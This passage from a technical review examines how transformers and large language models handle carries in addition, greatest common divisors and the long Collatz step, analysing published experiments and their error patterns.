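| 8 or less, carry from units | 236 + 125 = 361 | 100% | 96% | 99% |
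| 10 or more | 252 + 163 = 415 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| exactly 9, carry from units | 246 + 155 = 401 | 77% | 68% | 94% |
| exactly 9, no carry from units | 256 + 142 = 398 | 71% | 75% | 80% |

The errors fall almost entirely where the hypothesis predicts, but the models do much better than chance, and a preference for one answer cannot explain this. If a model ignored the units and answered "carry" 70% of the time when the tens sum to 9, it would get about 70% right in one of the last two sets and 30% in the other. Whatever its preference, the two scores would add up to about 100%. Mistral's scores add up to 148%, and those of the two Gemma models to 143% and 174%. All three must be using some information from the units column, though unreliably.

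Baeumel and colleagues also trained *probes*, simple classifiers that try to read a piece of information from a network's internal activations. While Mistral and Gemma were writing the hundreds digit, probes could read that digit accurately and the tens digit fairly well, but accuracy for the units digit stayed below 24% in every layer. They take this as evidence that the models ignore the units at that point. However, the units column affects the hundreds digit only through its carry, not through the digit it leaves behind. A probe given only the carry could predict 0 after a carry and 9 otherwise, and would be right for 19 of the 100 digit pairs. The low probe accuracy is therefore compatible with a model that represents the carry perfectly.

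Baeumel and colleagues found better evidence for the lookahead itself by intervening on a group of neurons in Gemma 2 9B that respond to the tens column. For example, they ran the model on 347 + 231, which has no carries, but set these neurons to the activations they have on 347 + 482, where the tens column carries. If these neurons signal the carry, the model should write 6 instead of 5 as the hundreds digit. Over 200 such pairs, the probability of the original digit fell by 49.6 percentage points and that of the next higher digit rose by 48.8.

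#### How often the heuristic should fail

Baeumel and colleagues calculate that the heuristic should get the first digit right 97.4% of the time. Two digits can have 19 different sums, from 0 to 18, and the heuristic has to guess only when the sum is 9, which gives (18 + 0.5)/19. This treats all 19 sums as equally likely, but ten of the hundred digit pairs sum to 9 and only one sums to 18. With random digits, the heuristic would have to guess one time in ten and should be right 95% of the time. Always guessing "no carry" would raise this to 95.5%, because only 45 of the hundred possible digit pairs in the units column produce a carry.

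The correction matters because Baeumel and colleagues present the heuristic as an upper bound on performance. On 5,000 random sums, Gemma 2 2B's first-digit accuracy was 92.2%, or 94.6% when the prompt included a solved example. Mistral scored 94.0% and 96.2%, so with an example it slightly exceeded the corrected bound. Gemma 2 9B scored 98.8% and 99.2%, above even the original bound. Weighting Gemma 2 9B's scores in the table by how often each case occurs implies an accuracy of about 98.5% on random sums, close to what Baeumel and colleagues measured.

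Adding more numbers makes the difficult case more common. With four numbers, a column can receive a carry of up to 3, so a column sum ending in 7, 8 or 9 does not determine the outgoing carry. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, for instance, the tens column sums to 28 and may carry a 2 or a 3. When k numbers are added, with k at most 10, a fraction (k − 1)/10 of columns with random digits are ambiguous, which is 10% for two numbers, 30% for four and 90% for ten. A model that guesses at random between the two possible carries would get 95%, 85% and 55% of first digits right. Baeumel and colleagues, again treating all sums as equally likely, predict 97.4%, 87.8% and 55.5%.

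The accuracy of Mistral and the Gemma models closely followed the predicted decline, but fell below it for sums of about eight or more numbers. Baeumel and colleagues suspect that the training data contained few sums this long. The close match on shorter sums suggests that the models lacked a more general method, rather than having one and failing to apply it to an occasional awkward pair.

Llama 3 8B scored 99% to 100% on all five test sets, because it writes all three digits of the answer together. On six-digit numbers, where it writes the answer as two tokens, its accuracy on the last digit of the first token dropped sharply when a carry from the tens had to pass through the hundreds. So a pretrained model can resolve a short cascade within a token but has trouble with carries that start more than one column beyond it. The larger Llama 3 70B got that digit right in 48% of such sums, compared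 with 67% when the hundreds column generated the carry and 79% when there were no carries. Since it often failed even without carries, they can't explain all of its errors.

### A square cut out of the training data

The lookahead study tests models as they are, whereas Hu and colleagues varied the training data. They fine-tuned GPT-2, an older pretrained model, on sums of two numbers between 0 and 99. After training on a random 70% of the 10,000 pairs, it got all the others right. When they instead removed the 441 pairs in which both numbers lie between 40 and 60 and trained on the rest, the model still answered correctly on removed pairs near the edges of that range but failed on those toward the middle.

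Hu and colleagues found similar holes when they moved the square, widened the range of numbers to 500 and enlarged the square to match, or used other models, including Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5. They also found similar holes in other tasks, such as modular addition. They conclude that transformers do arithmetic by relying on similar cases seen in training.

Unlike the sums in a rare subcase, the sums inside a missing square are not unusual. For example, 42 + 43 has no carry, and 47 + 48 has one ordinary carry. A model that fails on them has not learned the rule even for common inputs, whereas the networks that fail on cascades often add everything else correctly. The model also sees no examples from the square, but it sees a few from a rare subcase.

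Nearby examples help in the hole, where a model can do well by adjusting the answer to a neighboring sum, but they mislead on cascades. For example, 147 + 255 is 402, while its close neighbor 147 + 252 is 399, so a model that copies the neighbor's first digit gets the cascade wrong. Sums with cascades are scattered among ordinary ones, so a model that relies on similar cases will always have examples nearby and may still fail.

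The square may also remove part of the rule itself. Hu and colleagues ensured that every token in the test sums still appeared in training, but some steps of column addition did not. The square contains every sum in which both numbers have a 4 or 5 in the tens place. With two-digit numbers, only the tens column can receive a carry, so the training data lacks 4 + 4, 4 + 5, 5 + 4 and 5 + 5 with an incoming carry. These are four of the 200 unit rules that a column-by-column adder needs. Any square of this size or larger completely removes at least one pair of tens digits, wherever it is placed. When the excluded numbers ran only from 45 to 55, the training data still covered every unit rule, and GPT-2 made no errors.

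Results from models that wrote out their steps support this reading. When Hu and colleagues trained GPT-2 to add digit by digit on a *scratchpad*, the hole shrank to triangles along the lines where carries begin. The model could now do 42 + 43, which needs 4 + 4, a sum it could learn from the units column. It failed on 47 + 48, which needs 4 + 4 + 1, and on 57 + 58, because no training sum had 5 + 5 in the tens column with a carry into the hundreds. Hu and colleagues thought the model was mechanically reciting steps it had seen. But an adder that looks up each column in a learned table would fail on the same sums, and it would count as rule-based by their own definition.

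Missing steps do not explain all of GPT-2's failures. On the smallest square, GPT-2 did worse with a scratchpad than without one. When it answered directly, it also failed on many sums in the middle of the larger square, including some that involve no carry. A fairer test of a rare subcase would remove only the sums with a cascade, which form thin diagonal lines across the grid, and keep every unit rule in the training data.

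### Training a model to follow written rules

Hu and colleagues then gave the model the rule. In *rule-following fine-tuning*, the prompt includes a short Python program that adds two numbers digit by digit. The model learns to quote each line it applies, carry it out, and write down the updated digits, running total and carry before moving to the next.

The models trained on numbers of one to five digits and were tested on longer ones. Llama 2 7B got 91.1% of nine-digit sums right, compared with less than 40% after scratchpad training. GPT-3.5 needed only 100 training examples to exceed 95% on twelve-digit sums, more than 40 percentage points above the scratchpad version. The models always chose the right rule. Their errors came from mistakes in simple operations, such as deleting two digits from the end of a list instead of one.

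Writing down each carry changes the problem more than it changes how the network handles a rare case. A carry through ten columns becomes ten repetitions of a step that other sums also use, and for each one the model needs to look only at the current column and the carry it has just written. People also supplied the rule, so the experiment does not show that a model can infer one from examples. The test numbers were random, so few of the sums had long cascades, and the score does not measure those separately.

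### Digit circuits and heuristics together

Later work suggests that the bag of heuristics is more organized than its name implies. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) searched Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 models for neurons whose activity depends on the digits in a single column. Llama 3 8B has largely separate groups of these neurons for units, tens and hundreds, even though it reads and writes three-digit numbers whole.

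They tested the groups by swapping activations between sums. The model normally answers 578 to 347 + 231. If its units neurons get the activations they have on 261 + 512 = 773, only the units digit should change, giving 573. In Llama 3 8B, swapping the hundreds group's activations produced exactly the intended answer in 68.5% of additions, compared with 51% for the units group and 33% for the tens group. However, the groups were large, including about 60% of the neurons in each layer on average.

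None of those sums involved a carry. A separate experiment on Llama 3 8B swapped in activations from a sum whose tens column did carry. When the tens neurons got their activations from 347 + 482, the probability rose most for 528, which has the new tens digit but no carry into the hundreds. It rose much less for 628, which includes the carry, so the carry seems to come from elsewhere in the network.

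In Gemma 2 9B, unlike Llama 3, changing the tens neurons on the same two sums affected the hundreds digit. This is probably because the models write numbers differently. Llama 3 uses its tens neurons to produce the tens digit of the answer. Gemma 2 writes the hundreds digit first, and at that point the tens column matters only for whether there is a carry.

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues also looked for heuristics among the neurons most specific to each column. They found a neuron in the units group that responds to even results, and one in the hundreds group that responds to results from 900 to 999. These are the kinds of patterns that Nikankin and colleagues described, so the heuristics may be pieces of a column-by-column computation. The analysis was small and informal, but it shows how a heuristic can also be part of an algorithm. The last digits of two numbers determine exactly whether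 their sum is even. Whether the sum is above 900 depends on carries, and a neuron that relies on a rough estimate will be least reliable close to 900.

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku (2024) seems to combine the two approaches. According to Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues' summary of Lindsey and colleagues (2025), one pathway in the model estimates the sum and another determines its last digit. Combining them gives the exact answer if the estimate is close enough, without anything like a chain of carries.

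Newer models show the same weakness near a boundary in another task. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models which of two measurements is larger, such as 110 cm or 1.2 m. Accuracy was high when the measurements were far apart and dropped sharply when they were close. The team also tested what predicts how strongly Qwen3-4B-Base, a version without instruction training, prefers one answer when it compares metric lengths. In close cases, the true difference explained only 2% of the variation in this preference, while two crude cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, explained 76%. These cues usually give the right answer when the quantities are far apart, so the model can look as if it converts units when it does not.

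### Carries in written-out addition

Models often write a *chain of thought*, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. This should make carries easier if the model writes useful steps and uses them. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) studies how both abilities change during *post-training*, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It compares three successive versions of Olmo 3 7B Instruct on two-, four- and six-digit additions. The first version was trained on example answers, the second was also trained on preferences between answers, and the final one added reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers.

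Only the final version clearly improved when it wrote out its steps, with accuracy rising from 86.9% to 93.1%. The first version rose from 79.1% to 84.1%, which could be chance, and the second fell slightly. The difference between the first and final versions' gains was not statistically significant, so the final version may not have gained more. These figures exclude unfinished responses. For the final version, that removed about half of the six-digit problems, and the remaining ones may have been easier.

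In a second comparison, Dalton tested writing steps separately from using them by giving each version the chains of thought that the others had written. Given the same chain, all three versions answered about equally well, and they did best with chains from the final version. Later training seems to have improved the steps the model writes more than its ability to use them.

The evidence from inside the network is less clear. Probes could read the carries from the activations of both the first and the final version with similar accuracy. Dalton then tried to change one carry in the activations, and hence one digit of the answer. The most successful method did this in only 12.5% of 64 problems in the final version, and another never did. A network can contain information about a carry without using it in the form that a probe detects, but the methods for changing that information may also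 have been inadequate.

Interfering with the written text had more effect. Dalton blocked the model from attending to chosen statements in its chain of thought, then let it continue. Blocking the statement that applied a carry did little more damage than blocking a random one, perhaps because the preceding statement had already given the carry. When Dalton blocked both statements, the final version of the model changed the relevant digit significantly more often than when Dalton blocked a random pair. Other digits also changed and some responses failed to finish, so the damage was not limited to the carry.

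Across both ways of answering, all three versions did best on sums in which a carry runs through every digit, with 97% to 100% correct. They did worst, at 66% to 74%, on sums with digit patterns that suggest carries but contain no long chain. This is what one would expect from a patch that responds to the appearance of a cascade, since it would handle real cascades and misfire on lookalikes. But the full-cascade sums may simply be easier. Dalton notes that some of the long-carry problems are easier than the more varied ones with shorter carries. The test set includes 9999 + 1, whose answer also occurs in the public post-training data, and only 98 of the 128 problems at each length are distinct. High scores on such sums are therefore weak evidence that the models can handle cascades through arbitrary digits.

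### Long additions and tools

The models in these studies are small by current standards. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, tested larger ones from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model was given 100 random additions at every length from 1 to 100 digits and told to write only the answer. Every model's accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers got longer, except for a version of Gemini that could run code. Later models may do better, and these results do not show how well the tested models add when asked to write out every step.

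Two kinds of mistake accounted for 88% of Claude's errors, 63% of GPT-5's and 92% of Gemini's. GPT-5 and Gemini mostly misaligned the numbers, as if one number had shifted sideways by a few digits. Claude mostly made what Bie and colleagues call *close carry* errors, in which the model carries when a column's total, including any incoming carry, is 9, or fails to carry when it is 10.

Close carries resemble the cases that are difficult for a one-column lookahead, but the category is wider because a column can also total 9 when its digits sum to 8 and it receives a carry. Such a column can never produce a carry, so a model that checks it correctly should have no trouble. Bie and colleagues do not separate these cases, so their results fit both a model that looks one column ahead and one that estimates sizes and makes mistakes near the threshold for a carry.

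The errors behaved much as if they were independent. If a model gets each close carry wrong with probability p, independence implies that it should get a sum with n close carries right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Bie and colleagues tested this on sums with exactly 15 close carries, and the position of the first error often followed the predicted pattern, though several models were more reliable at the last close carry. About one column in five is a close carry, so a weakness that is hard to notice in short sums often causes failures in long ones. A model that gets 2% of close carries wrong would get only about two-thirds of 100-digit sums right, even if it made no other mistakes.

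Models that add accurately can still do poorly on closely related tasks. In *Can LLMs subtract numbers?* (2025), Qwen3-8B scored almost 100% on addition but only about 57% on subtraction, and OLMo-2-32B showed a similar gap. The models that Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues tested scored at least 99.5% on subtractions without borrowing or negative answers, so the difficulty probably lies in borrowing, negative answers or both, and not in subtracting single digits.

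A model that runs code doesn't have to do the arithmetic itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution usually wrote a short Python script, which carries correctly however many nines the digits produce. It still made some errors because it sometimes answered without running a script or miscopied the script's result.

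## Greatest common divisors and the Collatz sequence

Researchers had to build special test sets or examine activations to find out how networks treat long carries. For two other functions, the wrong answers were so regular that researchers could work out from them alone what the networks had learned. A simple formula also gives the frequency of each rare case in both functions, so researchers can check the explanation against the accuracy scores.

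### Thirteen correct values and 84.7% accuracy

The greatest common divisor (GCD) of two whole numbers is the largest number that divides both, so the GCD of 160 and 120 is 40. In *Learning the Greatest Common Divisor*, Charton (2023) trained small transformers to give the GCD of two random numbers between 1 and a million. The networks read and wrote numbers as digits in a fixed base, such as 10, and always trained on new pairs.

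Two random numbers have GCD k with a probability of about 6/(π²k²), which is 61% for a GCD of 1, 15% for 2, 2.4% for 5 and 0.006% for 100. Charton therefore tested models both on random pairs and on a set with about 1,000 pairs for each GCD from 1 to 100. Charton used the second set to count how many of the 100 GCDs a model got right.

In base 10, the best model answered 84.7% of random pairs correctly but got only 13 of the hundred GCD values right: 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 16, 20, 25, 40, 50, 80 and 100. Its accuracy was high because 84.3% of random pairs have one of these 13 GCDs, and about 82% have a GCD of 1, 2, 4 or 5.

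Three rules describe nearly all the answers, including the wrong ones:

- The model gives the same answer to all pairs that have the same GCD. This held for 99.9% of pairs.
- The correct answers are products of primes that divide the base. In base 10, these primes are 2 and 5.
- For any other GCD, the model answers with the largest of its correct values that divides the true one.

If the true answer is 15, for example, its divisors are 1, 3, 5 and 15. Only 1 and 5 are among the 13 values the model predicts correctly, so it answers 5. If the true answer is 7, only 1 qualifies, so the model answers 1. A base-2 model answers 1 in both cases.

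The rules also predict the accuracy in other bases. If a model gets all products of the base's primes right, its accuracy should be 6/π² multiplied by p²/(p² − 1) for each prime p that divides the base. This gives 91.2% for base 6, 84.4% for base 10 and 71.2% for base 15, and the best models scored 91.5%, 84.7% and 71.7%. Charton combines the primes incorrectly in an appendix and gets 88.6% for base 10 and 80.3% for base 15, so the rules fit the data better than the paper suggests.

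In base 31, accuracy was 61.3%, barely more than a model would get by always answering 1. Accuracy in each base hardly changed across networks from 300,000 to 700 million parameters, so a lack of capacity does not explain the missing values.

### Divisibility tests instead of Euclid's algorithm

The correct values are those that a network can recognize from the last digits of a number. In base 10, the last digit determines whether a number is divisible by 2 or 5, and the last two digits determine whether it is divisible by 4 or 25, but divisibility by 3 depends on every digit. The base-10 model learned to recognize 16, which requires the last four digits, but not 32, which requires five.

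Some models did learn small primes that do not divide their base, but only after long training in large bases. After 84 epochs (of 300,000 training pairs each), one base-1000 model correctly predicted the same 13 GCDs as the base-10 model. Its loss then stayed flat for about 100 epochs. Its accuracy on pairs with a GCD of 3 was 0.2% at epoch 188 and 93% at epoch 193. Charton compares this jump to grokking, although the model trained on fresh pairs and so had no fixed training set to memorize first. A large base probably helps because it makes numbers short. Numbers below a million have at most two digits in base 1000, and a number is divisible by 3 if the sum of its base-1000 digits is.

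The model took a long time to learn 3, even though 3 is a common GCD, because it required a new test. Rare GCDs that combined tests the model already knew took little extra training. A GCD of 3 is about 1,100 times as common as a GCD of 100, but the model got 100 right more than 100 epochs earlier, because 100 needs only the tests for 4 and 25. Once the model had learned to test for 3, it soon got nine new values right, each 3 times a value it already knew. One of these was 75, which occurs in about one pair in 9,000.

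Euclid's algorithm, the standard method, uses the same steps whether the GCD is 7 or 97, so it does not need separate tests for different divisors. It divides the larger number by the smaller, then repeats with the smaller number and the remainder until the remainder is zero. For 160 and 120, the first remainder is 40, and 40 divides 120 exactly, so the GCD is 40. A network that had learned this procedure might make mistakes on long calculations, but it would not answer 1 for every pair whose GCD is 7.

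Charton compares what the networks learned to a sieve, which sorts the pairs by one prime after another. The networks combine their tests in a general way, since a new test immediately works with the old ones. But the tests are special-purpose heuristics, and even a higher power of a known prime needs a new one. Charton expects a network would eventually learn every GCD this way, but it would always have more tests to learn because there are infinitely many primes.

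### More small numbers and more rare divisors

Charton then changed the training data in two ways. With *log-uniform operands*, one-digit numbers are as common as six-digit ones, and in 11% of pairs both numbers are below 100. With *log-uniform outcomes*, the probability of a GCD k falls as 1/k instead of 1/k², which makes large GCDs more common. The table shows how many values out of a hundred the best model in each setting got right.

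| Training pairs | Base 10 | Base 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform numbers, natural GCD frequencies | 13 | 22 |
| Log-uniform outcomes only | 14 | 31 |
| Log-uniform operands only | 48 | 71 |
| Both | 65 | 91 |

Across all bases, the best models got 73 values right with log-uniform operands and 91 with both changes. The models that got 91 right missed only the nine primes from 59 to 97.

Training on more small numbers helped much more than training on more rare GCDs. According to Charton, adding small numbers does not affect how often each GCD occurs, so the base-10 model went from 13 to 48 values without extra examples of the rare ones. Charton suggests that networks memorize easy cases such as the GCD of 6 and 9, much as children memorize multiplication tables, and that this helps them with harder cases. Oversampling rare GCDs raised the frequency of a GCD of 53, for example, from one pair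 in 4,600 to one in 275, but it helped mainly in combination with small numbers.

Oversampling lowered accuracy on common inputs. In base 1000, adding log-uniform outcomes to log-uniform operands raised the number of correct GCD values from 71 to 91 but lowered accuracy on random pairs from 99.1% to 97.9%. In base 2, accuracy on random pairs fell from 94.4% to 16.5% because the model no longer predicted a GCD of 1 correctly. Charton attributes this to a lack of examples, but 19% of the training pairs still had a GCD of 1, more than had any other value.

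Charton made 5% of the training pairs uniform across GCDs, so that rare GCDs appeared more often, with mixed results. A base-30 model learned to predict 27 GCDs correctly in 175 epochs instead of 660, but in most large bases, models predicted the same number correctly as before or fewer.

### When every divisor is equally common

The three rules no longer held when Charton made all GCDs from 1 to 100 equally common in training. At epoch 266, a base-10 model got 81% of random pairs right. One epoch later it got 6%, and after another epoch 4%. The number of GCDs it predicted correctly stayed at 14 or 15, but about half of them changed each time.

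The model was still sorting pairs by the same tests. Pairs with a GCD of 1, 3, 7, 9, 11 or 13 fail all the tests for 2 and 5, so the model could not tell them apart and gave them all the same answer. That answer was 1 at epoch 266, mostly 19 or 11 at the next epoch, and 73 at the one after that. When all the values in a group are equally common, no answer is better than the others, and small changes in the weights can switch the model from one answer to another.

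This explains the third rule. With natural frequencies, the most common GCD in each group is also the smallest, and it divides all the others. A model that gives every group its most common answer will therefore appear to choose the largest known divisor. The regular errors come partly from the network's tests and partly from the training distribution.

With longer training, models could get most GCDs right without following the rules. By epoch 740, a base-1000 model trained on equally common GCDs got 95 of them right. But it was correct for only 43% of pairs with a GCD of 1, 74% with a GCD of 2 and 85% with a GCD of 3. Its accuracy on random pairs could have been at most about 60%, compared with 84.7% for the first base-10 model, which got only 13 GCDs right.

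Repeating examples also helps, whether or not they are rare. Charton and Kempe (2024), in *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, trained base-1000 models on a billion uniformly drawn pairs. Models that saw almost only new pairs got 27 values right on average, while those that saw 25 million pairs about 42 times each got 62. Models trained on 600 million examples got 69 right when a quarter of the examples came from a set of 50,000 random pairs.

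Charton and Kempe also tried filling this small set with rarer GCDs. Leaving out all pairs with a GCD of 1 gave 65 correct values, and making all GCDs equally common within the set gave 56. Only a larger set with more small numbers and more rare GCDs did better than the best random set, reaching 73. So when oversampling repeats a small number of rare examples, any improvement may come from the repetition rather than their rarity.

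### Two loops

The second function comes from the Collatz sequence, which can start from any positive whole number. The number after n is n/2 if n is even and (3n + 1)/2 if n is odd. The Collatz conjecture is that every such sequence reaches 1. ProofAtlas, a website for computer-checked mathematics, lists it as open.

Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, trained transformers on the *long Collatz step*, which combines several steps of the sequence into one. It starts from an odd number and runs two loops:

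1. Replace n with (3n + 1)/2 until the result is even. Call the number of passes k.
2. Halve the result until it is odd. Call the number of halvings k′.

Starting from 27, the first loop gives 41, which is odd, and then 62, which is even, so k = 2. The second loop halves 62 once and gives 31, so k′ = 1. The answer is 31. Written as one formula, the result is

((3/2)^k (n + 1) − 1) / 2^k′.

For 27, the result is (9/4 × 28 − 1)/2 = 31. The arithmetic is simple once k and k′ are known, but their values differ from one number to the next.

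Both can be read from the last binary digits of n. Each pass of the first loop multiplies n + 1 by 3/2, which replaces one factor of 2 with a factor of 3. The loop ends when n + 1 has no factors of 2 left, so k is the number of factors of 2 it had at the start. This equals the number of ones at the end of n in binary. For example, 27 is 11011 in binary, which ends in two ones, and 28 is 2 × 2 × 7, so k is 2.

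The length of the second loop depends on the digits further left. Suppose n ends in 01, so that k = 1 and n = 4j + 1 for some whole number j. The first loop gives 6j + 2, and one halving gives 3j + 1. If j is even, n ends in 001 and 3j + 1 is odd, so the loop ends. If j is odd, n ends in 101 and the loop halves at least once more. The next binary digit determines whether another halving follows. Charton and Narayanan proved that the same pattern holds for every k, with each halving depending on one more digit.

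A pair of loop lengths, k and k′, therefore fixes the last k + k′ + 1 binary digits of the input. The last digit of an odd number is always 1, and each of the other k + k′ digits has the required value half the time, so inputs with that pair make up 1/2^(k+k′) of all odd numbers. Inputs with k = k′ = 1 end in 001 and make up a quarter of odd numbers. Inputs with k = 2 and k′ = 1, such as 27, end in 1011 and make up an eighth.

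### The same jumps in every base

Charton and Narayanan trained 56 transformers, one for each number base from 2 to 57. Each trained on about 300 million random odd numbers below a trillion, paired with the correct answers. The best models, in bases such as 24 and 32, reached 99.7% accuracy. Models in every even base except 38 reached at least 88%, while most in odd bases stayed below 83%. Accuracy rose in sudden jumps between levels that were the same in every base.

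Each jump came when a model began to distinguish one more binary digit at the end of its inputs. At first it treated every number as if k and k′ were both 1, which is right a quarter of the time. Next it separated numbers ending in 01 from those ending in 11, and treated those ending in 11 as if k = 2 and k′ = 1. The table gives the first four levels and some of the bases whose models ended at each level.

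| Binary digits distinguished | Newly correct (k, k′) | Total frequency | Final level for bases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 25% | 3 |
| 2 | (2, 1) | 37.5% | 11 |
| 3 | (1, 2), (3, 1) | 56.25% | 5, 13, 19 |
| 4 | (1, 3), (2, 2), (4, 1) | 71.9% | 7, 21, 27 |

At every level, a model treats each group of inputs it cannot distinguish as if they all had the group's most common loop lengths. The GCD models did the same with pairs they could not tell apart. The levels are the same in every base because the frequencies do not depend on how the numbers are written.

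The base does affect how well a model learns. In base 24, the last digit alone determines the last three binary digits, because 24 is divisible by 8. In an odd base, even the second-last binary digit depends on every digit of the number. It is still unknown how odd-base models compute this digit. Charton and Narayanan suspected that models first convert their input to binary, so they trained 108 models to convert numbers between bases. Only eight reached 98% accuracy, all in easy cases where one base is a multiple of the other. So odd-base models learn to tell binary endings apart even though similar models fail to learn the full conversion.

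### Too few halvings

The wrong answers show what a model does with loop lengths it has not learned. For 53, the first loop gives 80, and four halvings give 40, 20, 10 and finally 5, the right answer. The base-27 model handles at most three halvings when k = 1, so for 53 it would give 10.

The correct answer to this problem is always odd, but 25% of the base-27 model's answers were even. These even answers made up 88% of its errors, compared with the half one would expect if wrong answers were odd or even at random. Most were exactly two, four or eight times the correct answer, because the model had used the longest second loop it had learned for that value of k.

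In base 27, the model handled up to three halvings for k = 1, two for k = 2, and one for k = 3 or 4. Inputs with k from 1 to 4 that exceed these limits make up 7/32 of all odd numbers, so the predicted rate of exact power-of-two errors is 21.9%. These errors made up 21.6% of the model's answers.

Even-base models also underestimate the second loop, but they rarely give an even answer, since the last digit shows whether a number is odd. They usually give an odd number close to the doubled one instead. In base 26, the two numbers differed by 1, 13 or 169 in about 80% of these cases.

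When k is too large, models usually use the largest k they have learned and a single halving. This pattern accounted for 82% to 92% of such errors in the four bases that Charton and Narayanan report in detail. Their whole scheme explains about 97% of model errors on average.

### Loops or arithmetic

Charton and Narayanan conclude that the difficulty is in determining the loop lengths, not in the arithmetic. That explanation fits the odd-base models, which compute the formula correctly for the wrong k′, better than it fits the best models. In base 24, 93% of wrong answers were within 3% of the right one, whereas a loop that is one pass too short would change the answer by a factor of 2 or 2/3. The wrong answers tended to have the right first and last digits and errors in the middle, where networks also have the most trouble with multiplication. These models seem to use roughly the right loop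 lengths and then make arithmetic mistakes when the first loop is long.

A separate experiment supports the same conclusion. Charton and Narayanan trained models to predict only the loop lengths k and k′, without computing the result. In bases 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, they were 100% accurate. But the base-32 model that had to compute the whole long step got every input with k above 9 wrong. Since a similar network can learn the loop lengths in base 32, the arithmetic must be at least partly responsible for those errors. In odd bases, models trained on the loop lengths alone did worse than those trained on the full task, and never got beyond answering k = k′ = 1.

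The base-24 model failed on every test input with k of 11 or more. Only about one input in a thousand is of this kind, so these failures barely affect the model's 99.7% accuracy. However, 300 million training examples would include nearly 300,000 such inputs. The networks that learned cascading carries in five-digit addition were trained on fewer than two million additions in total, so training on many rare examples does not guarantee that a model will learn to handle them.

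The task is much easier without loops. In *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026) trained transformers on a single step, n/2 for even numbers and 3n + 1 for odd ones, using numbers up to 200,000. Models reached almost 100% accuracy in all six bases tested, all even, when the training set contained enough different numbers.

The number of different training numbers that models needed depended on how carries work in each base. When a number is tripled and 1 is added, the carry out of each digit in base 6 depends only on that digit. In base 8, the carry out of a 2 or a 5 can also depend on the carry into it, so changing the last digit can change the carries all along a run of these digits. Models reached 90% accuracy with about 400 different numbers in base 6 and about 6,000 in base 8. With slightly too few numbers, models in bases 8 and 16 made more errors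 as these runs got longer. Here, more ordinary training data fixed the rare case, and Gomezjurado Gonzalez did not need to oversample it.

### Rebalancing the loop lengths

Since models learn common loop lengths first, Charton and Narayanan tried showing them more of the rare ones. They used two new training distributions for k, both limited to values from 1 to 16. In one, all 16 values were equally common. In the other, the probability of each value was proportional to 1/k. They left the distribution of k′ unchanged and tested the models on ordinary random numbers.

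With either new distribution, the accuracy of every odd-base model fell to at most 1.3%, from between 25% and 89% with natural frequencies. These models must therefore have failed even when k = k′ = 1, which is true of a quarter of the test inputs. The even-base models kept working, but most did worse when all values of k were equally common. With probabilities proportional to 1/k, accuracy rose in 12 even bases and fell in 16. In the lecture slides *Transformers for Mathematical Discovery*, Charton calls the results disappointing and adds that imbalance matters.

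One possible reason is that the natural distribution gives an odd-base model a good starting point. A single formula is right for 25% of inputs, and the model can improve from there one binary digit at a time. When all values of k are equally common, the same formula is right for only 3% of training examples. This can't be the whole explanation, because the formula is still right for 15% of examples when the probabilities are proportional to 1/k, and the odd-base models failed just as badly in that case.

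Making all values of k equally common raised accuracy from 99.7% to 100% in base 24 and from 99.6% to 100% in base 48, rounded to one decimal place, although Charton and Narayanan say that rebalancing at best leaves performance unchanged. A model that still failed on every input with k of 11 or more could not score above 99.9%, so these models must have learned many of the longest loops. Both bases are divisible by 3, which makes tripling easier according to the single-step results. Rebalancing may have worked there because the models could already distinguish the loop lengths and do the arithmetic, and needed only more training examples with long loops.

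The contrast with the GCD is therefore weaker than it first appears. For both functions, rare examples helped most when the network already had most of what it needed. Showing the network more small numbers was the change that helped most with the GCD, and Charton and Narayanan report no such run for the long Collatz step.

### Deep properties or special cases

Charton and Narayanan write that their models avoid shortcuts and learn "deep mathematical properties of the problem", and there is good evidence for this. The models' answers nearly always follow the correct formula for some pair of loop lengths. When a model begins to recognize a new class, it answers it correctly almost at once, as if it already had the general formula. The connection between binary endings and the second loop is also far from obvious, and the researchers proved it after noticing the pattern in the models' answers.

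They also acknowledge that the models "do not learn a general algorithm, valid for all inputs". In another set of slides, *Mathematical Discovery*, Charton describes the result as "a series of special cases". The two descriptions are compatible, because a network can learn how inputs fall into classes without learning the procedure that produces those classes.

The models lack a step they can repeat as often as needed. A real loop keeps halving a number as long as it is even, so a model that had learned one would not stop at 10 when given 53. The base-27 model had to learn each additional halving separately for each value of k. Even the best models had a limit, just as the addition networks could handle only carries that fit within their trained length.

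Models do not handle the rare classes with special-purpose heuristics either. Until a model has learned a class, it applies the formula for a more common one, so its answer can be exactly double the correct one, with no sign of anything unusual.

The architecture may be part of the reason. These transformers have only five layers and must give the result without writing down any intermediate numbers, which limits how many steps of a loop they can carry out. Writing out each number in turn, as in 53, 80, 40, 20, 10, 5, might help, as writing out the steps did in multiplication. Charton and Narayanan did not test this, so the same networks might still be able to learn the loop itself.

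## Remembering one bit over long distances

The Collatz models lacked a step they could repeat as often as an input required. A *recurrent network* has such a step, because it reads a sequence symbol by symbol and updates a stored state with the same weights each time. A transformer instead looks back at all the earlier symbols at once. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) compared the two designs on a task that requires little except memory.

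### The flip-flop task

A flip-flop string consists of instructions, each with a bit after it. "Write" (w) stores its bit, "ignore" (i) comes with a random bit that has no effect, and after "read" (r) the network must output the stored bit. For example:

w 1 i 0 r 1 w 0 i 1 i 1 r ?

The answer is 0, because the latest write stored 0. The general rule is to find the latest write and copy its bit.

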